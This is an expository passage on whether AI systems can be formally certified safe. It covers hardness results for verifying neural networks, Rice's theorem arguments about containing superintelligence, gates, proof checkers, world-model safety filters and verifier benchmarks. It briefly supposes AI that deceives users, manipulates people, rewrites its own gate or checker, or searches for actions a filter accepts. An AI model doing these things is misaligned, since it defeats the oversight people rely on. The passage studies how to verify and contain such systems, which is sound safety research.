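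If a sound and complete verifier had an expected running time polynomial in the size of the network, B and 1/σ, whatever network the opponent chose, then every problem in NP would have a polynomial-time randomized algorithm that is right with high probability on every instance. This would mean NP ⊆ BPP, which most complexity theorists think is false. The same conclusion follows even if the verifier is this fast only at the noise level σ = 2^(−11), about 0.0005, and only for networks with one hidden layer, at most three inputs per hidden neuron, and original weights between −1 and 1.

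The proof needs formulas whose answers survive the noise. Johan Håstad had shown that it is NP-hard to tell apart two kinds of 3-SAT formula: those that some assignment satisfies completely, and those in which every assignment violates at least a tenth of the clauses. The reduction turns a formula with m clauses into a network whose highest output is

(m − u)/3,

where u is the smallest number of clauses that any assignment violates.

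With 600 clauses, the highest output is 200 if the formula is satisfiable and at most 180 if it is of the other kind. The verifier must decide whether the output can exceed 190, which leaves a margin of 10 on each side. The noise shifts the output by at most about 5.4 on average, and the probability that it changes the answer is below e^(−75). For an ordinary unsatisfiable formula, the best assignment might violate only one clause. The highest output would then be only 1/3 lower than for a satisfiable formula, and the noise could hide that difference. With Håstad's formulas, the margin and the effect of the noise both grow in proportion to m, so the same noise level works for networks of every size.

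The theorem rules out a verifier that is guaranteed to be fast on every network, including those chosen by an opponent. It does not show that trained networks are usually hard to verify, with or without noise. Fast verification may still be possible for networks with few inputs or few unstable neurons, networks whose output always rises with their inputs, and networks that have large margins as a result of training. The theorem also does not exclude a verifier that is fast only at higher noise levels.

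### Training that makes verification easier or harder

Developers can train a network to be easier to verify. In interval bound propagation, for instance, the training procedure computes bounds on the network's outputs over a box around each example, then adjusts the weights to make even the worst output within those bounds acceptable. A verifier that uses similar bounds may then need little or no branching. Kai Xiao and colleagues reported in 2019 that training networks to have more stable neurons made verification 4 to 13 times faster, on top of the gains from setting many weights to 0.

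The CORA team's benchmark at VNN-COMP includes networks from ordinary training, from interval bound propagation, and from set-based training, which has the same aim as interval bound propagation. Each network has seven layers of 250 neurons. In 2025, α,β-CROWN settled 153 of the benchmark's 180 questions, but it found the network unsafe in 131 of them. The totals combine all three kinds of training, so they do not measure how much the two special training methods help.

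Making a network easier to verify can make it less accurate. The two transformers in the ViT benchmark classify only about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, while the best image classifiers exceed 99%. The gap is partly due to their small size and to training that prepares them for altered images, both of which were chosen for robustness or verification.

Ordinary training may have the opposite effect, because it rewards performance and does nothing to keep the number of unstable neurons low. Some useful abilities may also be inherently hard to analyse. If a network learned to solve 3-SAT puzzles or to predict what programs do, questions about its outputs could contain instances of those hard problems. The results about random programs offer little reassurance here. Most random programs are easy to settle because they do so little, while training selects networks that do something complicated.

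There is still little evidence that ordinary training produces such hard instances. SoundnessBench shows that people can deliberately create networks whose failures are hard to find, but α,β-CROWN found them all. If a solver cannot determine whether one network is safe, the developer can also train another, because only one network needs to perform well enough and have a proof of safety.

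## The argument that undecidability rules out certified AI

Some researchers conclude from undecidability that nobody can certify an advanced AI as safe. Their argument has three premises:

1. An advanced AI can run any program.
2. Safety is a non-trivial property of behaviour, meaning that it depends only on what a system does, and that some systems have it and others don't.
3. Certifying an AI means deciding whether an arbitrary system has this property.

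Henry Gordon Rice published a proof in 1953 that no algorithm can decide such a property for every program. All three premises of the argument are disputed, though Rice's theorem is not.

### Rice's theorem

A property of programs is semantic if it depends only on what a program outputs for each input. By Rice's theorem, every non-trivial semantic property is undecidable.

The proof is a reduction from the halting problem. Take the property "never outputs a harmful command". A program that loops forever without output has this property. Let B be a program that lacks it, such as one that immediately outputs a harmful command. For any program M and input w, we can write a program N that runs M on w, discards the output and, if M halts, behaves like B.

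If M halts on w, N behaves exactly like B and is unsafe. If M never halts on w, N outputs nothing and is safe. Writing N takes a few lines and does not require knowing whether M halts. An algorithm that could decide whether any program is safe would therefore solve the halting problem. For a property that the silent program lacks, such as "answers every question", the same proof works if B is a program that has the property.

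### How far the proponents go

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues apply this reasoning to a superintelligence, a hypothetical agent far more intelligent than any human. They assume that it can simulate any Turing machine, takes the state of the world as input, and has at least one instruction that harms people. With that instruction as B, the proof above shows that no algorithm can decide whether a given program will harm people on a given input. They define containment as blocking a program when it would cause harm and allowing it otherwise. This requires deciding whether the program would cause harm, so they conclude that containment is incomputable.

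The 2016 preprint abstract of *Superintelligence cannot be contained* called "such containment" impossible, while the 2021 abstract limits the claim to "total containment". The later version acknowledges that people can predict what some programs will do. But it dismisses methods that verify restricted classes of programs, on the grounds that a superintelligence would be written in a language that can express any computation and would have the whole world as its input.

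Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026), in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, call perfect alignment "mathematically unattainable" for sufficiently general AI. They recommend using a variety of competing agents to keep one another in check. Undecidability alone does not show that perfect alignment is unattainable. It implies that no algorithm recognises every aligned system, but many aligned systems could still exist, and some could be easy to recognise.

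In *The Undecidability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that no verifier for general AI can be sound, complete and fast, even if the hardware is finite. He accepts that an algorithm can in principle check any one fixed, finite system, but concludes that only narrow AI can be certified as permanently safe. The preprint's title has changed between versions.

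Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, reaches a similar conclusion without Rice's theorem. One of his main arguments is that deciding whether an AI with m input bits is safe on every input is coNP-complete. He adds that tolerating a small error rate does not help, but his proof covers only error rates below 2^(−m), which do not allow even one bad input among the 2^m possible inputs. Yao suggests a limit of one failure per billion operations for high-stakes systems and counts this requirement among the hard cases. With 30 or more input bits, however, one in a billion is larger than 2^(−m), and the proof does not apply.

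Yao also claims that safe ReLU networks have zero volume in the space of all possible weights, so that training could never find one. The proof assumes that an arbitrarily small change in the weights can make any safe network unsafe. This is false for networks whose outputs stay some fixed distance from the unsafe range. Suppose a network computes max(0, wx + b) for x between 0 and 1, and outputs of 1 or more are unsafe. If w and b are both between 0 and 0.4, the output is at most 0.8. These safe networks fill a square in the space of weights.

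Even Yao does not rule out every kind of certified AI. The options he lists include limiting what an AI can do so that verification stays feasible, and developing systems that are safe by construction.

### Finite memory and deadlines

Rice's theorem concerns programs with unlimited memory and time, and no real machine has either. A computer with M bits of memory has only 2^M states. If it receives no input, an algorithm can therefore decide whether it ever enters an unsafe state, as with the tank with whole-litre levels. A deadline has a similar effect, because if a system always stops after T steps, the algorithm only has to check runs up to that length.

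But a finite check may still be impossible in practice. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) treats 2^80 steps as manageable and contrasts this with the 2^1,000,000 states of a machine with one megabit of memory, a number with more than 300,000 digits. The paper also argues that checking a computer requires a much larger computer. But following a single run takes only about twice the memory of the machine being checked, so the main obstacle there is time.

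Gumbau Mezquita has another objection, based on a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. A logical formula can describe a table that records a Turing machine's complete run, with one row for each step. Some finite table fits the description if and only if the machine halts. Therefore, no algorithm can list all the formulas that hold in every finite structure, so no algorithm can confirm every true safety claim about hardware of all finite sizes.

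This does not restore the original argument. Someone who buys a computer with 64 gigabytes of memory needs a guarantee for that computer, not for computers of every size. Some claims about every size are also easy to prove, such as the claim that a certain sorting program works on lists of any length. Trakhtenbrot's theorem shows only that no method proves all such claims.

### A safe tank with any program inside

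Rice's theorem does not strictly apply to real machines, because they are finite, but this is little help in practice. A more useful reply to the argument is that the theorem covers only properties of a program's behaviour. An algorithm can easily check many properties of structure, such as whether a program has fewer than 100 lines, or whether only one routine can send commands to a valve. If a structural property guarantees safe behaviour, a designer can build it in and a certifier can check it.

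In a version of the 100-litre tank example, a computer running an arbitrary program controls the slow valve. The designer puts a gate between the computer and the valve. The gate is a short routine that stores the tank's maximal safe set, K. Every minute, it reads the level, the flow and any change the program proposes. If the change leads to a state in K, the gate carries it out. Otherwise, or if the program has not responded in time, the gate lowers the flow by one notch or leaves it at 0.

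For example, at 84 litres with a flow of 6, the program might propose to leave the valve alone. The next state would be 90 litres with a flow of 6, which is outside K. The gate therefore closes the valve by a notch, and the next state is 90 litres with a flow of 4, which is in K.

Lowering the flow always leads from a state in K to another state in K, so a tank that starts in K never overflows. This holds for any program, even one that searches for counterexamples to Goldbach's conjecture or never answers. No algorithm can predict what every program will propose, but the safety certificate does not depend on the proposals.

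Alfonseca and colleagues' own proof uses the same idea. They assume that simulating a Turing machine harms nobody, whatever the machine computes, because it is isolated from the outside world. Only the harmful instruction that follows the simulation causes damage. But they also point out that a superintelligence could manipulate the people it talks to. A gate would then have to check text as well as valve settings, and nobody knows how to define an equivalent of K for harmless conversation.

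Melo and colleagues propose a gate for AI models in general. A program they call a judge checks each output against the input that produced it, and the system replaces any unacceptable output with a fixed acceptable one. If the model and the judge always halt, the system never releases an output that the judge would reject. They recognise that writing the judge is the main difficulty.

Agents pose a further difficulty because they act repeatedly. A judge that checks one output at a time may approve a series of steps that are each acceptable but together cause harm. Similarly, a gate that checked only whether the tank's next level was above 100 litres could let the tank reach 90 litres with a flow of 6, after which overflow is unavoidable. K excludes such states, but computing it requires an accurate model of the tank.

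### Approving only what was built

A certifier must never approve an unsafe system, but it may reject safe ones, provided that it approves a system good enough to use. It therefore does not have to give the right verdict on every system. Some safe systems have no certificate that a given certifier accepts, but a designer can avoid building them.

Researchers at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk made this point in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). They draw a comparison with mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement but Pythagoras's theorem still has a proof. They add that engineers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines.

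According to Alfonseca and colleagues, the best one can hope for in practice is a small but positive error rate in deciding whether a machine is harmful. This is true only if the certifier must answer yes or no every time, because one that may also answer "don't know" can avoid errors entirely.

"Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" illustrates the difficulty of containment with busy beavers. A busy beaver is a Turing machine that starts on a blank tape, eventually halts and writes at least as many symbols as any other halting machine with the same number of states. No algorithm can recognise all busy beavers, and in 2021 there were still about 40 five-state machines that nobody had proved to run for ever. In 2024, an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled all the five-state machines, including those that had served as examples of the difficulty, with a computer-checked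 proof. The general problem remains undecidable.

Melo and colleagues accept that Rice's theorem applies to AI, so they propose building AI systems from a finite set of components that have been proved safe, combined only through operations that preserve safety. This method can produce infinitely many safe systems. Developers would use only these systems, although others may also be safe. They develop the proposal further in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), the version published in *Scientific Reports*.

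Halting is Melo and colleagues' main example of a property that a system keeps when it is built from parts that have it. A neural network layer always finishes, so a finite stack of layers does too, but a loop might not. A language model adds words until it produces an end marker, which might never happen, so developers limit the length of its output. An agent calls the model repeatedly in a second loop, which needs its own limit. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that eventually forces the whole system into a final state it cannot leave. They would allow only about 32 final states so that specialists could inspect each one.

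They also suggest subtracting from the AI's reward a penalty that grows with time until it exceeds any possible gain. This is a weaker safeguard than the counter because it works only if the AI maximises the reward it was given, which is part of what a certificate would have to establish.

Melo and colleagues acknowledge that a system that always halts is not necessarily safe. Halting only makes safety decidable, and the check may still take far too long. Safety is also harder to preserve than halting when components are combined. For instance, two pipes that are each safe for a tank may overfill it together. Melo and colleagues leave applying their method to language models for future work.

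### Two verified programs

Programmers have already proved complex software correct. One example is seL4, a kernel, which is the part of an operating system that controls memory and determines which programs may communicate. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues announced a proof that its C code, roughly 8,700 lines, behaves as its specification requires. The proof took about 20 person-years. Of these, 11 were specific to seL4, and the rest went into tools that other projects could reuse. Designing and writing the kernel took only about two person-years. The team kept the kernel small and avoided features of C that would have complicated the proof.

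The other example is CompCert, a compiler that translates C programs into machine code and has been proved to produce machine code that behaves as the C program allows. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide whether two arbitrary programs behave alike, but CompCert's proof only has to cover the translations that CompCert makes. Xavier Leroy reported in 2009 that the proof had taken about three person-years and that the program and proof together came to 42,000 lines. In 2011, Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested a range of compilers on random programs and found errors in all of them. CompCert's errors were in parts that the proof did not cover, and about six CPU-years of testing found no wrong translations in the verified part.

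These programs are counterexamples to Alfonseca and colleagues' reasons for dismissing verification. C can express any computation, but that does not prevent proofs about particular C programs. Unpredictable inputs do not prevent them either, since the seL4 proof covers every sequence of requests that other programs might make. seL4 also runs whatever programs its users load. Later proofs show that, whatever code those programs contain, the kernel stops them from changing memory they have no permission to change, just as the gate protects the tank.

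The examples are weaker evidence that anyone could certify a large AI model directly. Both programs have precise specifications, and their developers designed the code with a proof in mind. A trained network has neither advantage if the requirement is not to harm people. seL4's original proof also assumed that the compiler and hardware worked correctly, and a certificate for an AI system would need similar assumptions about everything around it.

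### What automated proving changes

AI can now do some of the work of finding proofs. In 2026, for example, an internal Claude model found the core of the 3-SAT algorithm that refutes the exponential time hypothesis, with no human input. Verifying software is a different task, which usually involves finding invariants for the program. If AI can do this too, the person-years spent on seL4 and CompCert will no longer be a good guide to how much human effort such a proof takes.

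Nobody has to trust the AI that finds a proof, because a small checker can confirm every step, whether the proof came from a person, a reliable AI or one trying to deceive its users.

The undecidability and hardness theorems also apply to AI provers. An AI prover is a program, so if it never certifies an unsafe program, it will fail to certify some safe ones, however good it is. The worst cases also remain hard, because the shortest proof of a network's safety may be too long to write down. And a proof can only show that a system meets its specification, not that the specification captures what people want.

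### Systems that change themselves

A certificate for an AI may become worthless if the AI replaces part of itself or runs code it has written. Not running arbitrary subroutines, as CSER suggests, would avoid the problem, but many AI agents are useful because they write and run programs.

Gumbau Mezquita considers rules that turn one program into another. He proves that for some of these rules, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the change preserves its status as safe or unsafe. He infers that no algorithm can tell whether the next version of a system already known to be safe will also be safe.

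One of his own examples shows that that inference is wrong. In it, the property is that a program returns an answer for every input, and the rule changes a program so that it returns an answer only for the input 0. No changed program has the property, so an algorithm that always predicts that the property will be lost is correct for every program that had it.

A different example does support his conclusion. Suppose a system acts safely today but tomorrow will hand full control to whatever program it has stored. Deciding whether the system will stay safe means deciding whether an arbitrary program is safe, and by Rice's theorem no algorithm can do this in every case.

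A designer can avoid this by restricting the changes. In proof-carrying code, a technique that George Necula and Peter Lee introduced in 1996, new code must come with a proof that it is safe, and a fixed checker verifies the proof before the code runs. Suppose the first version of an AI is safe, and the checker accepts a replacement only if it comes with a proof that it is safe and will leave the checker in place. Then every later version is also safe.

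Gumbau Mezquita denies that separate certificates add up to a lasting guarantee, arguing that nothing guarantees each new check in general. But the checker only needs to never accept a false proof, and people can verify that once because the checker doesn't change. It will reject some safe improvements because they lack a proof. The AI must also wait for each verdict, or it would run uncertified code in the meantime.

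He also argues that using one AI to supervise another leads to an infinite regress. A supervisor as capable as the AI it checks needs a supervisor of its own, while a weaker one can observe only finitely many of the AI's actions and can miss the harmful ones. Testing does have this second limitation, because a program can pass every test and fail on the next input. A checker that reads proofs about code does not. For example, a short proof can show that a program that doubles whole numbers outputs an even number for every one of its infinitely many possible inputs. Checking a proof also takes much less ability than finding one, so the checker can be far simpler than the AI it supervises.

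The method is more limited if the AI may also replace the checker. Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. So if an AI accepts a new checker only after proving that the checker never approves a false claim, it cannot accept one that relies on the same axioms as the AI's own proofs. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in 2013 and called it the Löbian obstacle. Keeping the checker fixed avoids the problem but prevents the AI from ever adopting one with stronger axioms.

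Code that runs behind a gate needs no proof, as long as it cannot alter or bypass the gate. The argument from undecidability is strongest against an AI that may rewrite everything, including its gate and its checker, without proving anything first. No algorithm can identify all the safe systems of this kind, and testing the current version does not guarantee that the next is safe.

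## Certifying agents that plan with learned world models

The gate on the tank's valve works because its designer wrote down exactly how the tank behaves. A household robot would have to predict when coffee will spill or dishes will topple, and nobody has usable equations for that. Many researchers therefore train a network on videos and sensor recordings to predict what happens next, and let the robot use those predictions to plan.

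### The planning agent

Yann LeCun's 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, proposes an agent of this kind. Its main parts are

- an encoder, which turns an observation such as a camera image into a list of numbers z, the latent state
- a learned world model F, which predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action, z(k+1) = F(z(k), a(k))
- a cost C, which scores each predicted state
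- a planner, which searches for H actions that make the total cost of the next H predicted states as low as possible.

The agent carries out the first action, observes the result and plans again. This is model predictive control with a learned model. In later talks, LeCun proposed adding guardrails to the cost, which are terms that penalise dangerous predicted states. He argued that such an agent would be safe by design because it can only minimise its cost.

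If guardrails are only penalties in a planner's objective, a large enough gain can outweigh them. For example, if a planner for the 100-litre tank gains 12 points by filling it faster and loses 10 for a predicted overflow, the highest-scoring plan overflows the tank. To prevent this, either the penalty must exceed any possible gain, or the planner must discard every plan that violates a guardrail.

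Even a strict guardrail can fail if the planner doesn't look far enough ahead. Suppose the tank contains 84 litres with a flow of 6, and the planner looks three minutes ahead. If it leaves the valve alone for a minute and then closes it as fast as possible, the predicted levels are 90, 96 and 100 litres, so the plan passes. But the tank overflows in the fourth minute, and no action after the first minute can prevent this. A four-minute horizon rules this plan out and is enough from every other state too, because removing the tank's doomed states takes three stages. For the doubling system, x(k+1) = 2x(k) + u(k), the removal never finishes, so no finite horizon is enough. Requiring every plan to end in a control invariant set works for any horizon, but it depends on finding such a set.

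Parts of LeCun's proposal now exist. In 2025, LeCun's group at Meta released V-JEPA 2, a model trained on more than a million hours of video. A version trained further on 62 hours of robot recordings let robot arms pick up and place objects in laboratories it had not seen. Its cost function is the distance between the predicted latent state and the latent state of a goal image, and it includes no guardrails. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and co-founded Advanced Machine Intelligence, a company that develops world models.

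### Which parts are hard to check

Applying F to a fixed list of H actions is equivalent to running one deeper network. If F is a ReLU network and the input gives H in unary, deciding whether some starting state in a box leads to an unsafe prediction is NP-complete. A ReLU controller and F also combine into a single network, but if they run without a time limit, reachability is undecidable in general.

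Disturbances make the bounded problem harder. Suppose a controller sets x to true or false, a gust of wind then sets y to true or false, and the outcome is safe only if x and y differ. The controller can't guarantee safety, because y may match whatever x it chose, but it could if it chose x after seeing y. Over many rounds, safety requires some first action such that, for every disturbance, there is some next action, and so on. With finitely many choices in each round, these alternating conditions can express any quantified Boolean formula, and the problem is PSPACE-complete. A single sequence of actions no longer proves that the controller can stay safe, because the controller may need a different response to each of exponentially many sequences of disturbances.

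Fixing the controller removes the choice of actions from this chain. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) use this in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* to verify controllers that act on estimates from cameras. Only the disturbances and the estimation errors still vary, so finding the worst case means minimizing over both instead of solving a game between the controller and its surroundings.

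A planner that re-optimises at every step is also a fixed rule, but a complicated one. To show that an exact planner is unsafe, one must find a state and a dangerous action such that every other action scores no better under the planner's objective. This has the same "some, then every" form as backdoor detection. The planner's choice can also change abruptly between nearby states. If an obstacle is straight ahead, moving the robot by a millimetre may change the best plan from passing on the left to passing on the right.

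Real planners rarely find the exact optimum, because finding the best action for a ReLU world model is NP-hard even one step ahead. V-JEPA 2's planner draws 800 random candidates in each of ten rounds and takes about 16 seconds per action. Two searches from the same state can return different actions, so a safety proof has to cover every action the planner might return. Lin and colleagues avoided this difficulty for a simulated rover by storing its planner's choices on a grid. The grid had 100 values for each of three state variables and for time, which made 100 million points. At the same resolution, a system with 12 state variables would need 10²⁴ points even without time.

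Predictions are easier to trust and verify if the model shrinks differences between states. Suppose each prediction adds an error of up to 0.001 and multiplies earlier errors by at most L. After 20 steps, the total error is below 0.009 if L is 0.9, but it can exceed 6 if L is 1.5. The same growth affects the shapes that verifiers use to enclose the possible states.

Feedback can stabilize an unstable world. In the doubling system, the input u = −1.5x halves the state at each step, as long as |x| is at most 1/3. But if the planner follows a fixed list of inputs, an initial error of 0.001 grows to more than 1 in ten steps. Replanning corrects such errors, so an agent can be safe even if its long-range predictions are poor. For the same reason, checking each plan separately does not establish how the agent behaves over many steps.

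The agent's memory also affects decidability, because the state of the whole system includes everything the agent remembers. The problem can be undecidable if the agent can write unlimited notes, but it is decidable in principle if the agent keeps only the last few observations as rounded numbers.

### What closed-loop verifiers have achieved

Most closed-loop verifiers handle a simpler agent, a small network that maps the measured state directly to an action, and use known equations to describe the machine it controls. The verifier encloses all starting states in a simple shape, computes another shape that contains every state reachable one step later, and repeats this until the time horizon. If none of the shapes touches the unsafe set, the system is safe up to that horizon.

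Each shape is usually a little too large, and the excess accumulates. If a square turns by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around it has twice its area. Enclosing that box after another such turn doubles the area again, so after ten turns the box has 1,024 times the area of the original square.

The *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual competition for such verifiers. In 2026, four programs (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) attempted 12 benchmarks. The controllers had at most 1,000 neurons, and the systems had at most 12 state variables. The set of solved problems had hardly changed since 2025.

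*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, September 2026) presents CLIPPER, a program that treats all the time steps as one large computation and passes linear bounds through the controller and the machine's equations together. If the bounds are too loose, it splits the problem into cases, as single-network verifiers do. It can also split the range of a state variable midway through a run, which gave final enclosures about 1.4 to 1.7 times tighter than splitting only the starting states.

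| Benchmark | State variables | Neurons | Steps | ARCH-COMP 2026 | CLIPPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 100 | 50 | 0.1 to 3.2 s, all four programs | 0.5 s |
| Unicycle | 4 | 500 | 50 | 7 to 11 s, three programs | 79 s |
| Navigation, ordinary training | 4 | 128 | 30 | CROWN-Reach 135 s, CORA 412 s | 865 s |
| Navigation, robust training | 4 | 128 | 30 | 2 to 33 s, all four programs | 106 s |
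| Quadrotor | 12 | 192 | 50 | CORA 33 s, CROWN-Reach 58 min | Unsolved |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 512 | 40 | Unsolved | Unsolved |

The times are not directly comparable, because CLIPPER used discrete-time versions of the problems and different hardware. The two navigation controllers have the same size and task, but CORA took 180 times as long on the one with ordinary training. Long runs are hard to verify even for small systems. CORA verified a controller that balances a pole on a cart for ten seconds (500 control steps), but only after shrinking each side of the box of starting states to 40% of its length, which left less than 3% of the box's volume.

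Most of the looseness came from the equations of motion, so the network was often not the main obstacle. On the unicycle benchmark, only 7 of the 500 neurons were unstable in CLIPPER's initial pass, and CLIPPER did not split a neuron on any of these benchmarks.

Akinwande and colleagues also tested CLIPPER on a car that brakes for an obstacle using camera images. A generator network replaced the camera, producing an image from the distance to the obstacle and four random numbers. An earlier study had divided the car's distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and left 3,868 unsettled. CLIPPER settled 1,116 of these in 120 GPU-hours, but 1,105 of them could be settled by a simple argument about braking distance, without analyzing the network.

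*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, November 2026) presents ReachECO, a method for repairing controllers that fail verification. It works on controllers that divide the state space into finitely many cells and take one fixed action in each. If the verifier finds that a set of states may become unsafe, ReachECO looks for another action there. If no action works, it goes back a step and looks for an action after which every possible next set has a safe continuation. It then changes only the cells that need a different action.

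A car closing on the vehicle ahead at 40 metres per second needs more than 8 metres to avoid a collision if it can brake at 100 metres per second squared, an extreme value used in the benchmark. At 7 metres, no action can prevent the collision. ReachECO repaired five such cruise controllers, each a circuit with 256 small lookup tables in two layers, which had crashed in 12% to 33% of test runs before the repair. It took about 19 seconds per controller when only collisions were specified as unsafe, and about 2 seconds when it was given the exact set of states from which a collision is unavoidable. The system has only two state variables, and the enclosures stopped growing, so the guarantee has no time limit.

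ReachECO also certified three controllers, built as circuits with 2,048 lookup tables, for a docking task with a larger starting region than the one the competition's programs could not settle. The analysis ran for more than 850 steps, until every possible run had docked, and took between 15 minutes and just over an hour. The main difference was that Kresse and colleagues had chosen a kind of controller that is easy to verify. In a third task, a car with four state variables had to avoid two obstacles. It had no accidents in 1,000 simulated runs, but the verifier could not rule out a collision at the third step. Changing 39 cells was enough to certify the controller, in 42 seconds with a limit of 100 steps. The original controller may have had a rare fault, or the enclosures may have been too loose.

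Learned world models are far larger than any of these systems. V-JEPA 2's encoder has about a billion parameters, and the part that predicts the effects of actions has about 300 million. DINO-WM, another world model for robots, represents one camera image as 256 patches of 384 numbers each, so a single latent state has 98,304 numbers instead of 12. Single-network verifiers have handled a classifier with 138 million parameters, but only for one pass, whereas an agent applies its model repeatedly, to every state that its actions may lead to.

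### Safety filters for latent states

One can avoid verifying the planner by checking each action before the agent carries it out, as the tank's gate does. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built such a gate for learned world models, called a latent safety filter. They first train a classifier ℓ on images labelled safe or failed, so that ℓ(z) is negative for failures. They then look for a function V that satisfies

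V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max over actions a of V(F(z, a))}.

V(z) is the smallest safety margin on the best run from z, and the state z is doomed if V(z) is negative. In the tank, the margin is 100 minus the level. From 90 litres with a flow of 6, the best run has margins of 10, 4, 0 and −2, so V is −2. From 88 litres with the same flow, the smallest margin is 0, so the state is just safe. The tank's maximal safe set, K, is the set of states where V is at least 0.

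Nakamura and colleagues could not solve this equation exactly for a latent state of 544 numbers, so they trained another network to approximate V, using runs predicted by the world model. The filter allows the planner's action if V of the predicted next state is above a threshold. Otherwise, it replaces the action with the one that a second trained network outputs as the safest.

The filter worked well in tests, though not perfectly. For a simulated car with three state variables, where the true answer could be computed on a grid, the filter wrongly labelled 0.3% of states safe and 2.1% unsafe. The learned controller avoided the obstacle from 240 of 250 states from which an exact controller could avoid it. In a simulation where a robot had to lift a block without knocking over its neighbours, the filter reduced failures from 36% to 20% of runs. On a real robot arm, a poor controller spilled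 sweets from an open bag 63.6% less often with the filter.

The learned safe set is therefore an estimate of a maximal safe set, with no proof that it is even control invariant. Nakamura and colleagues state that even an exact solution of the equation would give an assurance only relative to the data used to train the world model and the classifier. When they trained a world model on data without right turns, the filter was too cautious because it treated failure as unavoidable in states where a right turn was the only escape. If the data had left out a way of failing, the filter could have been too permissive.

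The encoder can also discard information that matters for safety. Suppose it keeps the tank's level but not the flow. At 90 litres the tank is safe with a flow of 0 and doomed with a flow of 6, but both have the same latent state, so no filter can distinguish them. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, explain that a certificate for one state covers all others with the same latent state only if it includes a margin for the largest drop in safety between them. V is 10 litres with no flow and −2 with a flow of 6, so the margin here is 12 litres. Errors in the latent predictions require a further margin.

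To avoid accepting unsafe actions, such a filter has to refuse some safe ones. Mootz and colleagues measure the share of safe actions it must refuse by grouping similar latent states and actions into cells. If 60 of 100 recorded safe actions lie in cells without any unsafe action and 40 lie in cells with at least one, a filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse at least those 40 to accept no recorded unsafe action. In a navigation task, this share was lowest for a separate encoder trained only on safety labels. Its filter also refused the fewest safe actions and let the planner reach the most goals.

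Their filter has a statistical guarantee based on a method called conformal calibration. A trained classifier gives each action a danger score, and the designer collects scores for n unsafe actions that were not used in training. To accept at most a share δ of unsafe actions, the filter refuses any action whose score is at least the kth smallest of these, where k is δ(n + 1), rounded down. With 199 unsafe actions and δ = 5%, the threshold is the tenth smallest score. The guarantee holds even if the classifier is poor, but the filter will then typically refuse more safe actions.

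But the guarantee is an average over calibration sets and new cases, and it applies to one step at a time. If the planner proposed 20 unsafe actions and the filter's errors were independent, the filter could have up to a 64% chance of accepting at least one. The guarantee also requires new unsafe actions to resemble those in the calibration set. Changing the planner, or letting it search for actions that the filter accepts, could break this condition. Finally, the guarantee assumes a backup controller that keeps the system safe whenever the filter rejects an action.

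*When World Models Lie* (2026) proposes a filter that adjusts to prediction errors during use. The filter uses recent errors to build a set of states the robot might reach, and evaluates an action by the lowest V in that set. The filter reduced failures in simulations and on hardware, but V still comes from a learned model that may be wrong.

### Errors that free computation would not remove

Even a computer that could instantly answer every reachability question, including the undecidable ones, would answer them only for the model it was given.

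One of Lin and colleagues' tests shows that computing speed may matter little. An aircraft taxis along a runway, using a network to estimate its position and heading from camera images. With three state variables and a fixed controller, checking whether the aircraft can leave the runway within 20 seconds takes at most two seconds. The aircraft is safe if the network's errors stay within limits that cover 99.68% of the errors on test images, but not if the limits are widened to cover 99.7%. The test images came from a flight simulator, so no calculation on them can show how large the errors will be on a real runway in bad weather.

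The model of the tank could also be wrong. In the model used to define K, water enters only through the valve. If an unnoticed leak adds a litre per minute, a tank in K with 88 litres and a flow of 6 rises to 95, 100 and 103 litres, even though the valve closes as fast as it can. The proof is correct for the modelled tank but does not cover a tank with this leak. Making the model more cautious does not always help, because the maximal safe set is empty if the model allows for a permanent leak.

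An error in the unsafe set can remain even if every prediction is right. If the tank supplies a cooling system and the unsafe set contains only overflow, a controller that keeps the valve shut forever avoids the unsafe set but lets the machinery overheat. A learned classifier can also leave out failures, such as those that nobody labelled or that don't show in the images. *AnySafe* (2025) lets the user specify what to avoid by giving the filter an image while the robot is running. This makes the unsafe set easier to change, but somebody still has to think of the danger first.

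### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes building AI systems around three elements. A world model describes how the AI's actions affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a certificate that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The paper's co-authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, as well as Clark Barrett, who later worked on CLIPPER, and Alessandro Abate, who later worked on ReachECO.

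The proposal allows a certificate to cover a particular plan, or a gate that limits what the AI can do, so it does not require a proof about a network's weights. The world model can range in quality from an opaque trained network to a model that experts can inspect. Where probabilities are unknown, the model can contain a range of possibilities and the proof can cover the worst one.

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that proofs can give strong guarantees about symbols but not about the physical world, and that the threats that worry people most are too complex to model. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless, for example, would require predicting its effects on human bodies in far more detail than anyone can. Dickson adds that even an accurate model would need data about the present state of the world that nobody can collect. Anyone can download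 and check a mathematical proof, but relying on a certificate for a physical machine requires inspecting the machine, more than once if somebody could alter it.

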